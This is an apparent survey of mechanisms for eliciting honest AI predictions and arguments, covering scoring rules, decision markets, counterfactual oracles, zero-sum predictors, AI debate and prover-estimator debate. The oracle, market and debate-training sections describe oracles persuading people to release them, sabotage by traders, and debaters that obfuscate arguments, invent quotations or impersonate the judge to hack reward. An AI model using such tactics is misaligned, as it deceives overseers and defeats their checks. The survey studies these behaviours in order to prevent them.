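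*Decision Scoring Rules* (Oesterheld and Conitzer) characterizes all the rules that reward both a good recommendation and an honest prediction about it. These rules are equivalent to giving or selling the expert shares in the overseer's project, where each share pays in proportion to the overseer's utility. Under the rule above, an expert that reports r buys 2r shares for a total price of r², and each further share costs more than the last. The expert stops buying when the price of the next share reaches its expected value, so the report reveals that value.

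They also prove that if a rule gives good incentives for the recommendation, it can strictly reward honesty only about the best action, its expected utility, and any evidence the overseer observes before acting. Rewarding the expert for the rest of the prediction would again favour predictable actions. Suppose the best action leads to ten equally likely outcomes, while a bad action leads to one bad outcome for certain. On a version of the Brier score with a maximum of 1, an honest expert expects to score 0.1 for the best action and 1 for the bad one.

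For AI oracles, this approach requires the overseer to measure how good the outcome is. Hudson objects that people find it hard to specify their utility, and that an outcome could change the overseer's values or ability to report them. An expert that holds shares in a measured quantity also has a motive to raise the measurement by any available means, and the oracle proposal was meant to avoid that kind of motive.

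### Markets that decide, and traders who sabotage

Several experts could trade in a decision market, which keeps a current probability of success for each action and pays each trader for the change in score. Chen and Kash give an example in which the market shows 0.8 for the first action and 0.3 for the second, while a trader believes the correct probabilities are 0.8 and 0.75. Honestly raising the second figure to 0.75 earns the trader nothing, because the overseer will still take the first action. If the trader reports 0.81 for the second action, the overseer takes it, and under the share-based rule the trader expects to gain about 0.20. Later traders with the same beliefs have no reason to correct the 0.81.

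Randomizing the decision doesn't guarantee honest reports. In another of Chen and Kash's examples, the overseer takes each of two actions with a chance proportional to its predicted success. The market already shows the correct probabilities, 0.8 and 0.7, but a trader who knows they are correct does best by moving both to 0.75, so the overseer can no longer tell from the market which action is better. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) reports that a suitable random decision rule can make honesty optimal for myopic traders.

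Traders may also influence the outcome by acting outside the market. Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009) consider a market on whether a terrorist attack will happen, which may give a trader a reason to carry one out, and an internal company market on a product release, which may reward sabotage. Suppose an employee lowers the probability of a successful release from 0.9 to 0.5 in a market that uses the Brier score. The employee loses 0.24 if the release succeeds and gains 0.56 if it fails, so after the trade a failure is worth 0.80 more to the employee than a success.

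Shi and his co-authors characterize the proper rules that never reward actions against the overseer's interest, which they call principal-aligned. The share-based rule is an example for a single agent, since it always pays 2r more after a success than after a failure. With n agents, however, a principal-aligned scheme may in the worst case have to pay roughly n times as much as one without this safeguard. The market is cheap because each trader takes over the previous trader's position, so their payments cancel. But a trader who lowers the probability then profits from failure, and if every trader must instead have a stake in success, the payments no longer cancel. Oesterheld and Conitzer similarly conclude that expert advisers should not be able to "short-sell" shares in the project.

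### The counterfactual oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose a counterfactual oracle to remove a prediction's influence on the outcome in the cases that are scored. As a worst case, they assume that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent and that at least one of its possible answers would persuade people to release it, after which it would receive the maximum reward.

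1. The overseer asks for the value of some quantity F, such as a company's share price in three months.
2. The oracle gives an answer o.
3. With a small probability, an "erasure" occurs. Nobody ever reads the answer, and an automatic system waits for the true value of F and pays the oracle with a proper scoring rule.
4. If no erasure occurs, the oracle receives zero and the system shuts it down. Only then do people read the answer.

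The reward is I · S(F, o), where I is 1 if there is an erasure and 0 otherwise. The oracle's reward therefore depends on its answer only when there is an erasure, and in those cases the answer cannot affect F because nobody sees it. The best answer is E(F | erasure), the expected value of F when nobody reads the answer. A manipulative message would not increase the reward, because nobody reads it if there is an erasure and the reward is 0 if there isn't. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) confirms this with a causal diagram in which the actual state of the world has no path to the oracle's reward.

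Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody read the prediction, a company earned a fixed baseline profit. If people read it, the company earned 70% of the baseline plus 60% of the predicted profit. The network learned only from cases where the prediction was erased before anyone read it, and its error fell to zero in those cases but not in the others. For a company with a baseline of 6, it correctly predicted 6 for the unread case, but publishing that prediction raised the profit to 7.8. A published prediction of 10.5, the fixed point, would have come true.

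The oracle reports honestly on a world that usually doesn't occur. This is useful for a warning, since people want to know what would happen if nobody acted on it. It is much less useful to someone who needs to know what will happen after everyone has read the forecast.

The design also limits which questions the oracle can usefully be asked. An automatic system must be able to score the answer, and what happens during an erasure must make the answer informative. An oracle asked whether a medical treatment works will give useful advice only if doctors test the treatment even when they cannot read its answer. The overseer must not respond to an erasure by asking a second oracle, because the first would then predict a world in which people read the second one's answer. Rare erasures also slow learning, since an oracle with 1% of its answers erased learns from only one answer in a hundred. *Counterfactual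 Planning in AGI Systems* proposes a variant that avoids wasting real answers by making erasures happen only in the world model that the system uses for planning.

The overseer can ask several questions at once and add up the scores, or ask for the most likely value of a quantity and its probability. The second request lets the oracle choose what it is scored on, so Armstrong and O'Rourke require the expected score to rise with the probability. The RLCR formula is again the simplest rule that meets this condition.

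Their second design, the low-bandwidth oracle, lets its answers influence events but limits how much each answer can convey. It chooses from a short list of answers that its designers believe are safe, perhaps only "yes" and "no". People read every answer, so a prediction that a share price will rise could still cause the rise. The design works best for questions whose right answer doesn't change when people hear it.

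### Two predictors in a zero-sum game

Hudson's joint scoring rules let the overseer read every prediction and always take the best action. Two predictors each state what would follow from every available action. After the overseer acts, each predictor receives its own strictly proper score for the chosen action minus the other's score:

S(r₁, x) − S(r₂, x) for the first, and S(r₂, x) − S(r₁, x) for the second.

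With more than two predictors, each receives its own score minus the average of the others' scores. When the predictors disagree about an action, the overseer believes the most favourable prediction, and then takes the action that looks best. Computing the scores does not require knowing which outcomes the overseer prefers.

In the earlier example, where A succeeds with probability 0.5 and B with probability 0.1, a single expert preferred B because it was easier to predict. With two predictors, B is easier for both, so neither gains an advantage from it. If both are honest, each expects a score of zero. If the first claims that A has only a 0.05 chance while the second is honest, the overseer believes the second and takes A, and the first expects to lose 0.45², or about 0.20. If both tell this lie, the overseer takes B and both expect zero, but either could then gain 0.20 by telling the truth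 about A. If one of them exaggerates B's chance to 0.9, the overseer takes B and that predictor expects to lose 0.8², or 0.64.

Hudson's main theorem generalizes this argument. If all the predictors know the true probabilities, then in every equilibrium (a set of reports from which no predictor can gain by deviating alone), the overseer takes the best action and every prediction about that action is honest. A second theorem shows that any symmetric scoring rule that achieves this must have the zero-sum form, so developers cannot expect these incentives to arise by accident.

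The predictors have no reason to lie about actions the overseer doesn't take, but only a limited reason to be honest about them. Both could claim that B has a 0.3 chance without losing anything. However, if an untaken action is nearly as good as the best one, a predictor can't lie too much about it, because its rival could overstate how good the action is just enough to get the overseer to take it, and then win on accuracy. The overseer can get strictly honest predictions about more actions by randomizing and, unlike in Chen and Kash's scheme, can randomize only among acceptable actions.

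The overseer must also describe the actions in enough detail. For example, if someone chooses a restaurant without specifying a dish, the predictors can still influence what that person orders. More detailed descriptions produce an enormous number of actions, but Hudson proves that the overseer can find the best one by repeatedly splitting the set in half, which takes about ten comparisons for a thousand actions. If another predictor first guesses which action the overseer will take, one comparison can be enough.

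Hudson tested the method in a small simulated environment with eight actions and eight outcomes. To create the problem, Hudson let the model adjust its predictions during training according to how they affected the overseer's choice. With an ordinary log score, the model became very accurate about the action the overseer took, because it steered the overseer towards predictable actions. Its accuracy across all actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the overseer's utility stopped improving. With the zero-sum score, accuracy across all actions and the overseer's utility both kept rising, whether the model competed with an exact copy of itself or with a slightly different version made by randomly switching off parts of the network.

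A second experiment started with a model that had already learned to manipulate. Competition between slightly different versions removed more of the manipulation, and removed it faster, than training that ignored the prediction's effect on the choice. Competition with an exact copy did about as well as that simpler training, as one would expect from their nearly identical updates. The experiments support the theorem, but they provide little evidence about models that find ways to influence people without their developers building in the incentive.

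The most restrictive assumption is that the predictors have the same information. Suppose both know that A succeeds with probability 0.5, but only the first knows that B succeeds with probability 0.45, while the second believes 0.30. If the first reports 0.51 for B, the overseer chooses B, and the first expects to outscore the second by 0.15² − 0.06², or about 0.019. If the first reported honestly, the overseer would choose A, and its expected margin would be zero. Using two copies of one model reduces differences in information, although copies may also find it easier to cooperate against the overseer.

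If the overseer can measure success, two experts with different information can split the work. One recommends an action and receives a share of the result, while the other predicts what the recommended action will lead to and receives an ordinary proper score. Neither can gain by misleading the overseer within its own task, as long as the second expert's prediction doesn't affect the decision or its outcome. Under Hudson's scheme, the overseer doesn't need to measure success but has to compare whole distributions of possible outcomes before acting, which could be very hard for a decision with many consequences.

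## Debaters paid by the judge's probability

Hudson's two predictors compete with each other, and the overseer scores them after seeing what happened. AI debate is meant for questions where the overseer never sees an outcome to score against. In a debate, two models argue in front of a judge, and the judge's opinion determines their reward.

### The original game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed the following game:

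1. Two agents see a question.
2. Each states an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. A human judge reads the debate and decides who said the most true and useful things.
5. One agent's gain is the other's loss, so each tries to maximize its chance of winning.

The game trains a model by having it debate copies of itself. After training, the developer can stop at the second step and use the answer.

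"AI safety via debate" gives the example of choosing where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't have to weigh every reason for and against each place, because each debater picks the argument that most damages the other's answer.

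This lets a weak judge settle questions about very large computations. Suppose Alice states how many primes are below a million and how many of those are in the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must be wrong, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half again, and after about twenty splits they disagree about a single number, which the judge can test. A judge who can only do fast computations could use debate to settle any question in the class PSPACE, which covers everything computable with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. A judge who hears only one agent can settle the questions in NP, whose answers can be checked quickly given the right evidence.

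The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues treat as an empirical matter. They hope that, if the claim holds, both agents will tell the truth as convincingly as they can in every equilibrium. In their first test, two agents revealed a few pixels of a handwritten digit to a classifier that acted as the judge. Debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 48.2% to 85.2% with four pixels and from 59.4% to 88.9% with six. This was a favourable case because neither agent could lie about a pixel.

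### Scoring the judge and scoring the debaters

Experimenters who know the right answer can reward the judge with a proper scoring rule. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), the judge assigns a probability to each answer, earns more for a higher probability on the correct one, and loses some of the reward for every extra round. The judge therefore stops when another round would teach too little to make up for the penalty. In a progress update from autumn 2023, Anthropic described a similar approach that trains a judge on questions with known answers, using a fixed group of debaters.

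Suppose a debater's reward is the judge's final probability for its answer. The debater then does best by maximizing the expected value of that probability. Its own belief about the question does not affect this calculation, although its beliefs about the judge do. Because the reward is linear in the judge's probability, a debater that is 60% sure of its answer has as much reason to push the judge towards certainty as one that is 99% sure. Debate also violates two of the five assumptions behind the honesty guarantee, because the debaters' task is to influence the outcome, and the outcome is the judge's opinion instead of the fact in question. Any pressure towards honesty has to come from the opponent and the judge.

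A calibrated judge gives debaters some incentive to be honest. Suppose two answers start out equally likely, and the judge always ends with 0.8 on one and 0.2 on the other. Because the judge is calibrated, a debater defending the right answer receives 0.8 in 80% of debates and 0.2 in the rest, or 0.68 on average. A debater defending the wrong answer averages 0.32. A debater that can choose its answer should therefore choose the one it believes. But the judge is calibrated for the debaters it has already judged. Once training changes how they argue, the answers it rates at 0.8 may no longer be right 80% of the time.

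### Ways to divide the reward

In the original game, the winner receives the whole reward, so a debater gains all of it by moving the judge's probability from 0.49 to 0.51 but gains nothing by moving it from 0.30 to 0.45. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) make the reward more gradual by asking an AI judge for eight independent verdicts. One debater receives r, the share of votes in its favour, and the other receives 1 − r.

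Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, suggested that the judge state separate probabilities, p₁ and p₂, for the two debaters' answers. The first debater receives p₁ − p₂ and the second p₂ − p₁. In one physics question from OpenAI's debate experiments, an ice cube with a large air bubble floats in water, and the debaters must say what happens to the water level when the ice melts. The first debater correctly says that the level stays the same, and the second says that it falls. The second is considering a misleading final argument, that the bubble makes the ice take up more room than its meltwater will. The probabilities in the table are invented for illustration.

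| How the debate ends | Judge on "same" | Judge on "falls" | First debater | Second debater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second debater adds nothing | 0.70 | 0.20 | +0.50 | −0.50 |
| Misleading argument succeeds | 0.50 | 0.40 | +0.10 | −0.10 |
| First debater exposes it | 0.90 | 0.05 | +0.85 | −0.85 |

If the first debater exposes the argument with probability e, the second expects a payoff of −0.10 − 0.75e from using it, which is better than −0.50 whenever e is below about 0.53. The calculation would not change even if the second debater were certain that the level stays the same. Under the winner-takes-all rule, it would lose in all three cases, so it would have no reason either to use the argument or to avoid it. The difference payoff gives training a more detailed signal, but it also rewards deception that only partly succeeds.

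Both debaters receive zero if they give the same answer. Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, objected that the debaters would learn nothing from such rounds, and that two copies of one model will often agree. Breaking ties in favour of the first speaker avoids this, but once the first speaker has taken the best answer, the second does best with a plausible lie. A judge who knows this may stop listening to the second speaker. To fix this, Kosoy proposed having two agents give the answers and two others argue about them. A coin toss, hidden from the judge and the arguers, decides which answering agent is rewarded for its own answer and which is penalized for the judge's confidence in its rival's answer.

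In *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, Demski proposes dropping the zero-sum payoff. After each turn, the judge assesses only the new argument. A debater gains 1 point for apparently refuting the previous argument, loses 2 if its own argument is refuted, and scores 0 for conceding. Points accumulate, so a debater that has lied once has no reason to keep lying to rescue its position.

The penalty has to exceed the gain because the debate may end before an opponent can refute a false reply. Suppose the debate ends with probability 0.1 after each turn, a false reply earns 1 point, and an honest opponent would certainly refute it if given a turn. With a penalty of 1 for being refuted, the expected value of the reply is 1 − 0.9 × 1 = 0.1 points, so the debater gains by lying. With a penalty of 2, it is 1 − 0.9 × 2 = −0.8 points, so the debater should concede.

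Honesty is an equilibrium of this game, but there may be others. If every argument, true or not, has a false refutation that would fool the judge, a debater who distrusts its opponent may concede at once to avoid repeated losses. Vojtech Kovarik had already argued against departing from zero-sum rewards. Suppose pointing out a flaw raises a debater's chance of winning by 5% but has a 10% chance of confusing the judge. If both debaters lose points when the judge is confused, the debater may keep quiet about the flaw. After a discussion with Rohin Shah, Demski conceded that he had not given much of an argument for preferring his payoffs. If a dishonest debater can always find another convincing reply, the judge cannot tell an honest equilibrium from a dishonest one, whatever the payoffs.

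Elizabeth Barnes, who worked on the OpenAI experiments, proposed letting a debater give up some of its score to choose which disputed claim the next stage of the debate is about. The judge trusts a disputed claim only if a debater has given up score to defend it. The proposal is aimed at circular arguments, in which each claim rests on another that eventually rests on the first. A debater whose argument ends in something the judge can check will give up the score, because it expects to win the point. One with a circular argument would keep giving up score without ever reaching something the judge can check. If a debater must give up 0.1 to pursue a claim and gains 0.5 when the claim is settled in its favour, pursuing it makes sense only if the chance of success is above 0.2. Of all these reward schemes, this one is the most like a bet, because a debater's willingness to give up score depends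 on its confidence, though that confidence is still about what will convince the judge.

### Whether an honest judge makes honest debaters

Demski argued that a judge who simply says which answer is more likely to be true would train the debaters badly. In his example, the debaters disagree about the sum of a long list of numbers, and the judge can add only two at a time. The debaters are supposed to split the list, state the sum of each half and argue about the half in dispute, as with the primes. Early in training their statements are unreliable, so the judge learns little from a claimed half-sum, and a debater earns nothing by stating one. Catching the opponent in an error doesn't earn much either, because it doesn't show that the debater's own total is right.

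A different problem arises late in training if the first debater usually gives the right answer, because an honest judge will come to expect that and discount whatever the second debater says. In an imaginary dialogue by Demski, the first debater announces a total of 92 and refuses to support it. The second offers half-sums and asks for a rebuttal. The first replies that the judge already trusts the first debater more, and that saying anything further would only expose it to attack.

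Paul Christiano replied that the judge should draw conclusions from what the debaters choose not to challenge. With no time left, the judge gives its best guess. With N + 1 steps left and no challenge, it assumes that each statement could have survived a debate of N steps. A debater who justifies its answer should then beat one who doesn't, because the other debater could have objected. Christiano acknowledged that this assumption is false early in training, and that even at the end it is only roughly true that neither debater expects to gain much by a challenge. He said that how much a judge can infer from a claim that survives N steps was "basically the open research question".

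Demski asked Christiano what happens when a debater does object, and Christiano pointed to rules that he, Barnes and colleagues had developed at OpenAI in late 2019 and described in *Writeup*. Demski said this was what he had needed to see, though it did not settle all his doubts. In the OpenAI experiments, people debated tricky physics questions, with one debater always defending the right answer. The researchers wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading. Unstructured debates fell short of this even when clever, motivated judges spent about an hour, because dishonest debaters dodged questions and steered attention away from the weak parts of their case.

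Under the revised rules, each debater supports its position with two to four short claims and may object to the other's. If a debater challenges an objection, the next round is about that objection alone, and whoever wins the last round wins the whole debate. A debater can therefore lose the debate over one false claim if its opponent can find it. Dishonest debaters then exploited vague wording, claiming to have meant whatever suited them at the time. To stop this, the researchers let each side question an earlier copy of its opponent and quote any inconsistency to the judge. Even then, an argument could be so large that the honest debater knew it was flawed but could not say where. The next section takes up this problem.

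*Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (Heckett and Conitzer, 2025) treats the judge's rule as something to design. For example, a politician wants to know whether past rises in the minimum wage coincided with higher or lower productivity. Two economists, one on each side, must each submit four supporting cases, which the politician can verify. One side has 32 genuine cases and the other has 8, but the politician doesn't know which is which. Both economists can easily find four, so a politician who judges only by the submitted cases can't tell which side has more.

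The politician can do much better by announcing an arbitrary preference in advance, such as one for countries with seven letters in their names. The preference has nothing to do with wages, but the side with more cases is more likely to satisfy it. The stronger side can choose four of its 32 cases in 35,960 ways, while the weaker side can choose four of its 8 in only 70. In the full scheme, the politician gives each possible selection about a 0.45% chance of being favoured, so the stronger side can expect about 162 favoured selections and the weaker side about 0.3. A favoured selection beats an ordinary one, and a table drawn at random beforehand decides between two favoured ones. If each economist knows which cases the other has, the right side wins at least 99.99% of the time. If they don't, the politician can rank all possible selections at random, and the wrong side wins at most about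 0.2% of the time.

These figures depend on the strong assumptions that the judge can verify every submitted case, knows roughly how the evidence might be distributed, and keeps to the announced rule whatever the debaters say. They also assume that the better side has many more arguments, which might not be true if an AI can invent plausible ones. A practical judge could hardly announce the scheme, since it involves about 129 million markings. Heckett and Conitzer prove that deciding whether a perfect rule exists is NP-complete in general, so no efficient method is known. They also give a case in which a rule that sometimes leaves the result to chance has an error of 0.05, while any rule that always names a definite winner has an error of at least 0.056. Their work supports part of Demski's complaint, because the judge who gives the best incentives follows a rule fixed in advance instead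 of stating an honest opinion at the end.

### What debate training does to models and judges

Early experiments with short debates about reading passages did not significantly improve judges' accuracy. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) then trained a model to win debates about such passages, assigning it the wrong answer half the time. Judge accuracy rose by 4 percentage points, a small gain but very unlikely to be due to chance. The paper also compared debate with consultancy, in which one model argues for an assigned answer without an opponent. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael said that the AI judge in earlier work had believed the consultant about 90% of the time, so the team trained a calibrated judge. Even with this judge, only debate produced a significant gain.

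Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied how training affects the answers themselves. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition-style mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. One copy of the model, Alice, wrote a solution, and another, Bob, criticized it. In the baseline, the judge saw only Alice's solution. The researchers used the correct answers to measure progress but not to compute rewards.

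Without a critic, Alice soon learned to deceive the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions included comments that impersonated the judge or Bob, and by 60% nearly all did. Her reward kept rising while her accuracy fell. With Bob as the critic, the judge's verdicts stayed about as closely related to the truth as before, and accuracy held near its peak of 74.7%, compared with 72.6% for the baseline and 77.3% for a model trained on the true answers. Avoiding the collapse in accuracy matters more than the two-point gain over the baseline, since developers without the true answers would not know when to stop training.

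Bob's reward of 1 − r, however, led him to attack even in runs where the researchers instructed him to confirm correct solutions and criticize only serious flaws. He often conceded early in these runs but rarely did by the end, when he behaved just like a Bob instructed to attack. In preliminary runs without a word limit, his critiques grew longer and he won almost every debate by exploiting the judge's preference for length. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this. When the researchers weakened the judge, Bob invented quotations from Alice's solution, and the judge often accepted them. Kenton and colleagues think that without such restrictions debate training will by default teach models to manipulate the judge. They also report that a concurrent experiment by Wells and others likewise produced more accurate solutions but increasingly spurious critiques.

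Training a debater to lead the judge to the truth was also hard. In a separate test, Bob was rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, whichever side it favoured, but he improved only slowly. The difficulty was in persuading the judge, since Bob learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones when trained to classify them himself.

A critic also needs to know something the judge doesn't. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) proposes that debate helps when the critic is better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Across all combinations of two judge sizes and two prompts, results with debate barely changed, while results with consultancy depended heavily on how well the judge could do alone. This is consistent with the proposal, though the critic and judge shared a base model, so the gap in skill between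 them was small.

The most recent evidence on human judges comes from *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). The experiments involved 507 people and covered unfamiliar scientific and technological topics such as mirror life. Each judge chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and then chose again. The researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a mistaken view of the topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate, but barely changed with a single adviser, going from 51.3% to 48.8%. Even after a debate, accuracy was not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Combining several judges' votes, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

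Among the AI judges, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose with debate from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. The debaters in this study had no training in debate, so the results are weak evidence of how well people would judge debates between models trained to persuade them.

Penalizing debaters for pursuing a claim works only if they can judge their own chances, and models have been poor at this. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) ran 60 debates on policy questions among ten models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini. After each of three rounds, both debaters privately stated their chance of winning. The average was 72.9% after the opening speeches and 83.3% after the last, although only one side can win. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides' final estimates were at least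 75%.

Confidence also rose when models debated identical copies of themselves, from 64.1% to 75.2%. Even when they were told that their chance of winning was 50%, their confidence rose from 50.0% to 57.1%. A model that always reported 83% and won half its debates would average a Brier score of about −0.36, compared with −0.25 for always reporting 50%. Nobody had trained these models with a score for their stated chances, so such training might correct much of the error. Until it did, both debaters would often pay to pursue the same claim because each expected to win.

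## Debate in which one side bets against the other's probabilities

The debate rules that Barnes, Christiano and colleagues developed at OpenAI did not stop one dishonest tactic. A debater defending a false claim can split it into so many parts that neither side can say which one is wrong, though both know that one is. Barnes and Christiano (2020) called this the obfuscated-arguments problem in *Debate update* and had no fix for it. In prover-estimator debate, proposed in 2025, the honest side states probabilities and its opponent bets against them, so the honest side no longer has to find the flaw.

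### Flaws that neither side can find

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, illustrate the problem with a number x that is the product of two large primes. Both debaters know that x is not prime, because a standard test quickly shows it, but finding the factors is so hard that the security of the RSA cryptosystem depends on that difficulty. The dishonest debater claims that x is prime, divides the numbers between 1 and x into ranges, and says that no range contains a factor. Under the earlier rules, the honest debater has to pick a range that does contain one, which amounts to factoring x. If it guesses, it will probably guess wrong and lose.

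The judge can't accept the honest debater's word that there must be an error somewhere, because a dishonest debater could say the same about any long and correct argument. Barnes and Christiano thought a judge might learn to distrust the primality argument in particular, since it looks quite unlike an honest proof. Their experiments with human debaters worried them more because, as far as they could tell, they could build an obfuscated argument for every physics question they were studying.

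Their general recipe for defending a false claim F is to choose a related statement A that is about as likely to be true as false, and to assert both "A" and "A implies F". Exactly one of these is false, because the implication fails only when A is true. Each can be split again in a similar way, giving four statements, one of them false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 statements, and all but one are true.

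Barnes and Christiano had already allowed debaters to attach probabilities to their claims, and had found that the judge couldn't simply favour whichever debater came closer to the truth, because in 98% of cases a debater who says 99.99% would beat one who honestly says 98%. They used a logarithmic scoring rule instead, which puts the honest debater in this example about 0.09 ahead on average. This rewards honest doubt, but somebody still has to check hundreds of statements to have a good chance of finding the false one.

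They concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if random checking would expose a flaw, either because the argument is short or because it would take many errors to make its conclusion wrong. They no longer expected debate to settle every question in PSPACE when debaters have realistic amounts of computing power. They expected it to settle only questions in MA, which researchers believe is a much smaller class, and where a debater can write out the whole proof for a checker. Writing out the whole proof is often impractical too. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) points out that the version of a computation that a human can judge may be far too long for the AI to produce, even when the AI's own version is short.

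### The rounds and the bets

In prover-estimator debate, the prover defends an answer and the estimator only states probabilities. Both know a simple rule for computing a claim's answer from the answers to its subclaims, such as "true if all of them are true" or "true if most of them are".

1. The prover answers the main question yes or no, and the estimator states a probability that the answer is yes. A random draw with that probability gives a provisional answer. If it matches the prover's answer, the prover earns a small initial reward.
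2. The prover bets that the estimator's probability is too low or too high, or declines to bet. It also splits the claim into subclaims.
3. The estimator states probabilities for the subclaims, including how the answer to one depends on the answers to the others.
4. A random draw from these probabilities gives provisional answers to the subclaims. The rule combines them into a provisional answer to the claim, and this settles the bet.
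5. The prover picks one subclaim, which becomes the claim for the next round, together with the probability the estimator gave it.
6. In the last round a human judges the remaining claim directly, and that judgement settles the last bet.

The rounds count down from d to 0, and in round k the prover receives

rᵏ · a · (m − p),

where p is the estimator's probability for the current claim, m is the result that settles the bet (1 for true, 0 for false), and a is 1 for a bet that p is too low, −1 for a bet that it is too high and 0 for no bet. The estimator receives the same amount with the opposite sign. Since r is less than 1 and k is falling, the stakes grow by a factor of 1/r each round. The initial reward is smaller still, at r to the power d + 1.

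In every round except the last, the estimator's own later statements settle the bet. An estimator that contradicts itself therefore loses money immediately, but one that lies consistently is not penalized until the human judges the final claim.

### Ten subclaims, one of them false

Suppose a dishonest prover splits a false claim into ten subclaims, all of which must be true for the claim to hold. Exactly one subclaim is false, and neither side can tell which. The prover picks a subclaim and bets on it. The table gives the prover's winnings as a share of the stake.

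| Estimator's probability for each subclaim | Prover's bet | Subclaim true (9 in 10) | Subclaim false (1 in 10) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | Too high | 0 | +1.0 | +0.10 |
| 0.9 | Too high | −0.1 | +0.9 | 0 |
| 0.9 | Too low | +0.1 | −0.9 | 0 |
| 0.8 | Too low | +0.2 | −0.8 | +0.10 |

An estimator that assigns 0.9 to each subclaim loses nothing on average, whichever subclaim the prover picks and whichever way it bets. If the estimator assigns 1.0 instead, it loses an average of 0.1 per bet. The prover therefore gains nothing by obfuscating, even though nobody finds the flaw.

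The payment is linear in p, which would normally give whoever reports p a reason to exaggerate. But here, as in de Finetti's bets, the prover sees p before choosing which side of the bet to take, so it can profit from any error it recognises.

This makes the estimator honest only in a limited sense. If it knew that the seventh subclaim was the false one, it could still say 0.9 for all ten and lose nothing, as long as the prover couldn't tell which one was false. The bet requires only that no test the prover could compute would, on average over many questions, distinguish answers drawn from the estimator's probabilities from the correct answers.

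The estimator also has to account for how the ten subclaims depend on each other. If it treated them as independent, the random draw would make all ten true with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. An estimator that had just called the main claim certainly false would then lose 0.35 of the stake to a prover that bet "too low". To avoid this loss, it has to say that exactly one subclaim is false and that each is equally likely to be false. Barnes and Christiano had run into the same problem and asked debaters for probabilities conditional on earlier answers.

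The first version of the protocol also carried these conditional probabilities into the next round, which let the prover profit even against a perfectly informed estimator. If the random draw makes the first nine subclaims true, the estimator must give the tenth a conditional probability of 0. The prover can then pick the tenth, which is true nine times in ten, and bet that 0 is too low. If the draw has already produced a false subclaim, the conditional probability of the tenth is 1, and the prover can bet that this is too high. Across both cases, the prover gains an average of 0.18 of the stake. The corrected version of July 2026 removes this profit by carrying forward the overall probability of the chosen subclaim, which is 0.9 in this example.

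### Stability and the growing stakes

A dishonest estimator can use the same probabilities against a true claim. Suppose all ten subclaims are true, but the estimator says that the main claim is false and that one unknown subclaim is to blame. The prover bets that the first probability, 0, is too low, and wins nothing because the random draw always includes a false subclaim. In the next round, the prover can win 0.1 of the stake by betting that a probability of 0.9 for a true subclaim is too low. The estimator has spread its error over ten subclaims, so each probability is off by only 0.1, and the prover recovers the full amount only if the stake has grown tenfold.

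The more sensitive a conclusion is to its subclaims, the smaller the errors the estimator needs in their probabilities to support a lie about the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call a split ρ-stable if changing the probability of every subclaim by at most ε, starting from the correct answers, changes the probability of the conclusion by at most ρε. A claim that requires all ten of its subclaims to be true has ρ = 10.

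Evidence that works by majority is sturdier. Suppose we accept that a drug works if most of twelve studies are sound and show a benefit, and eight do. To overturn the conclusion, an estimator has to cast doubt on at least two of the eight together. If it assigns a 0.4 probability to two of them, chosen at random, being wrong, the conclusion loses 0.4 in probability and each study loses 0.4 × 2/8 = 0.1. The ratio of these losses, ρ, is 4. If only seven of the twelve had shown a benefit, one bad study would overturn the result and ρ would be 7.

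The corrected protocol sets r = 1/ρ, so in the drug example the stakes quadruple each round. If the estimator misstates its probability for the drug by 0.4 but is truthful about the studies, it loses 0.4 of the current stake. If it hides the first lie by misstating its probability for each study by 0.1, it loses 0.1 of a stake four times as large, which is the same amount. Repeating this in later rounds only postpones the loss until the human judges the last claim.

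Backing each step of a fragile argument with many independent pieces of evidence and taking a vote can make the argument less fragile. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the protocol doesn't check whether the evidence is independent, and the technique is unsafe if it isn't. For example, eight studies that all use the same faulty dataset provide little more evidence than one.

### What the theorems promise

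The guarantee for honest provers, called completeness, requires that the prover can answer every subclaim it produces and that its splits are ρ-stable. If each condition fails on at most a fraction γ of questions, then on at least a fraction 1 − 2γ of them an honest prover can expect a total reward of at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, whatever the estimator does and however much computing it uses.

Soundness, the guarantee against dishonest provers, needs neither condition. For any fixed prover and any small allowance η, there is an estimator that holds the prover's average reward below

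(share of questions the prover answers correctly) / ρᵈ⁺¹ + η.

The prover then gains almost nothing from the bets, so nearly all its reward comes from the initial draw, where it does best by giving the true answer. Soundness does not require stability, so a dishonest prover gains nothing by choosing fragile splits or subclaims that nobody can solve.

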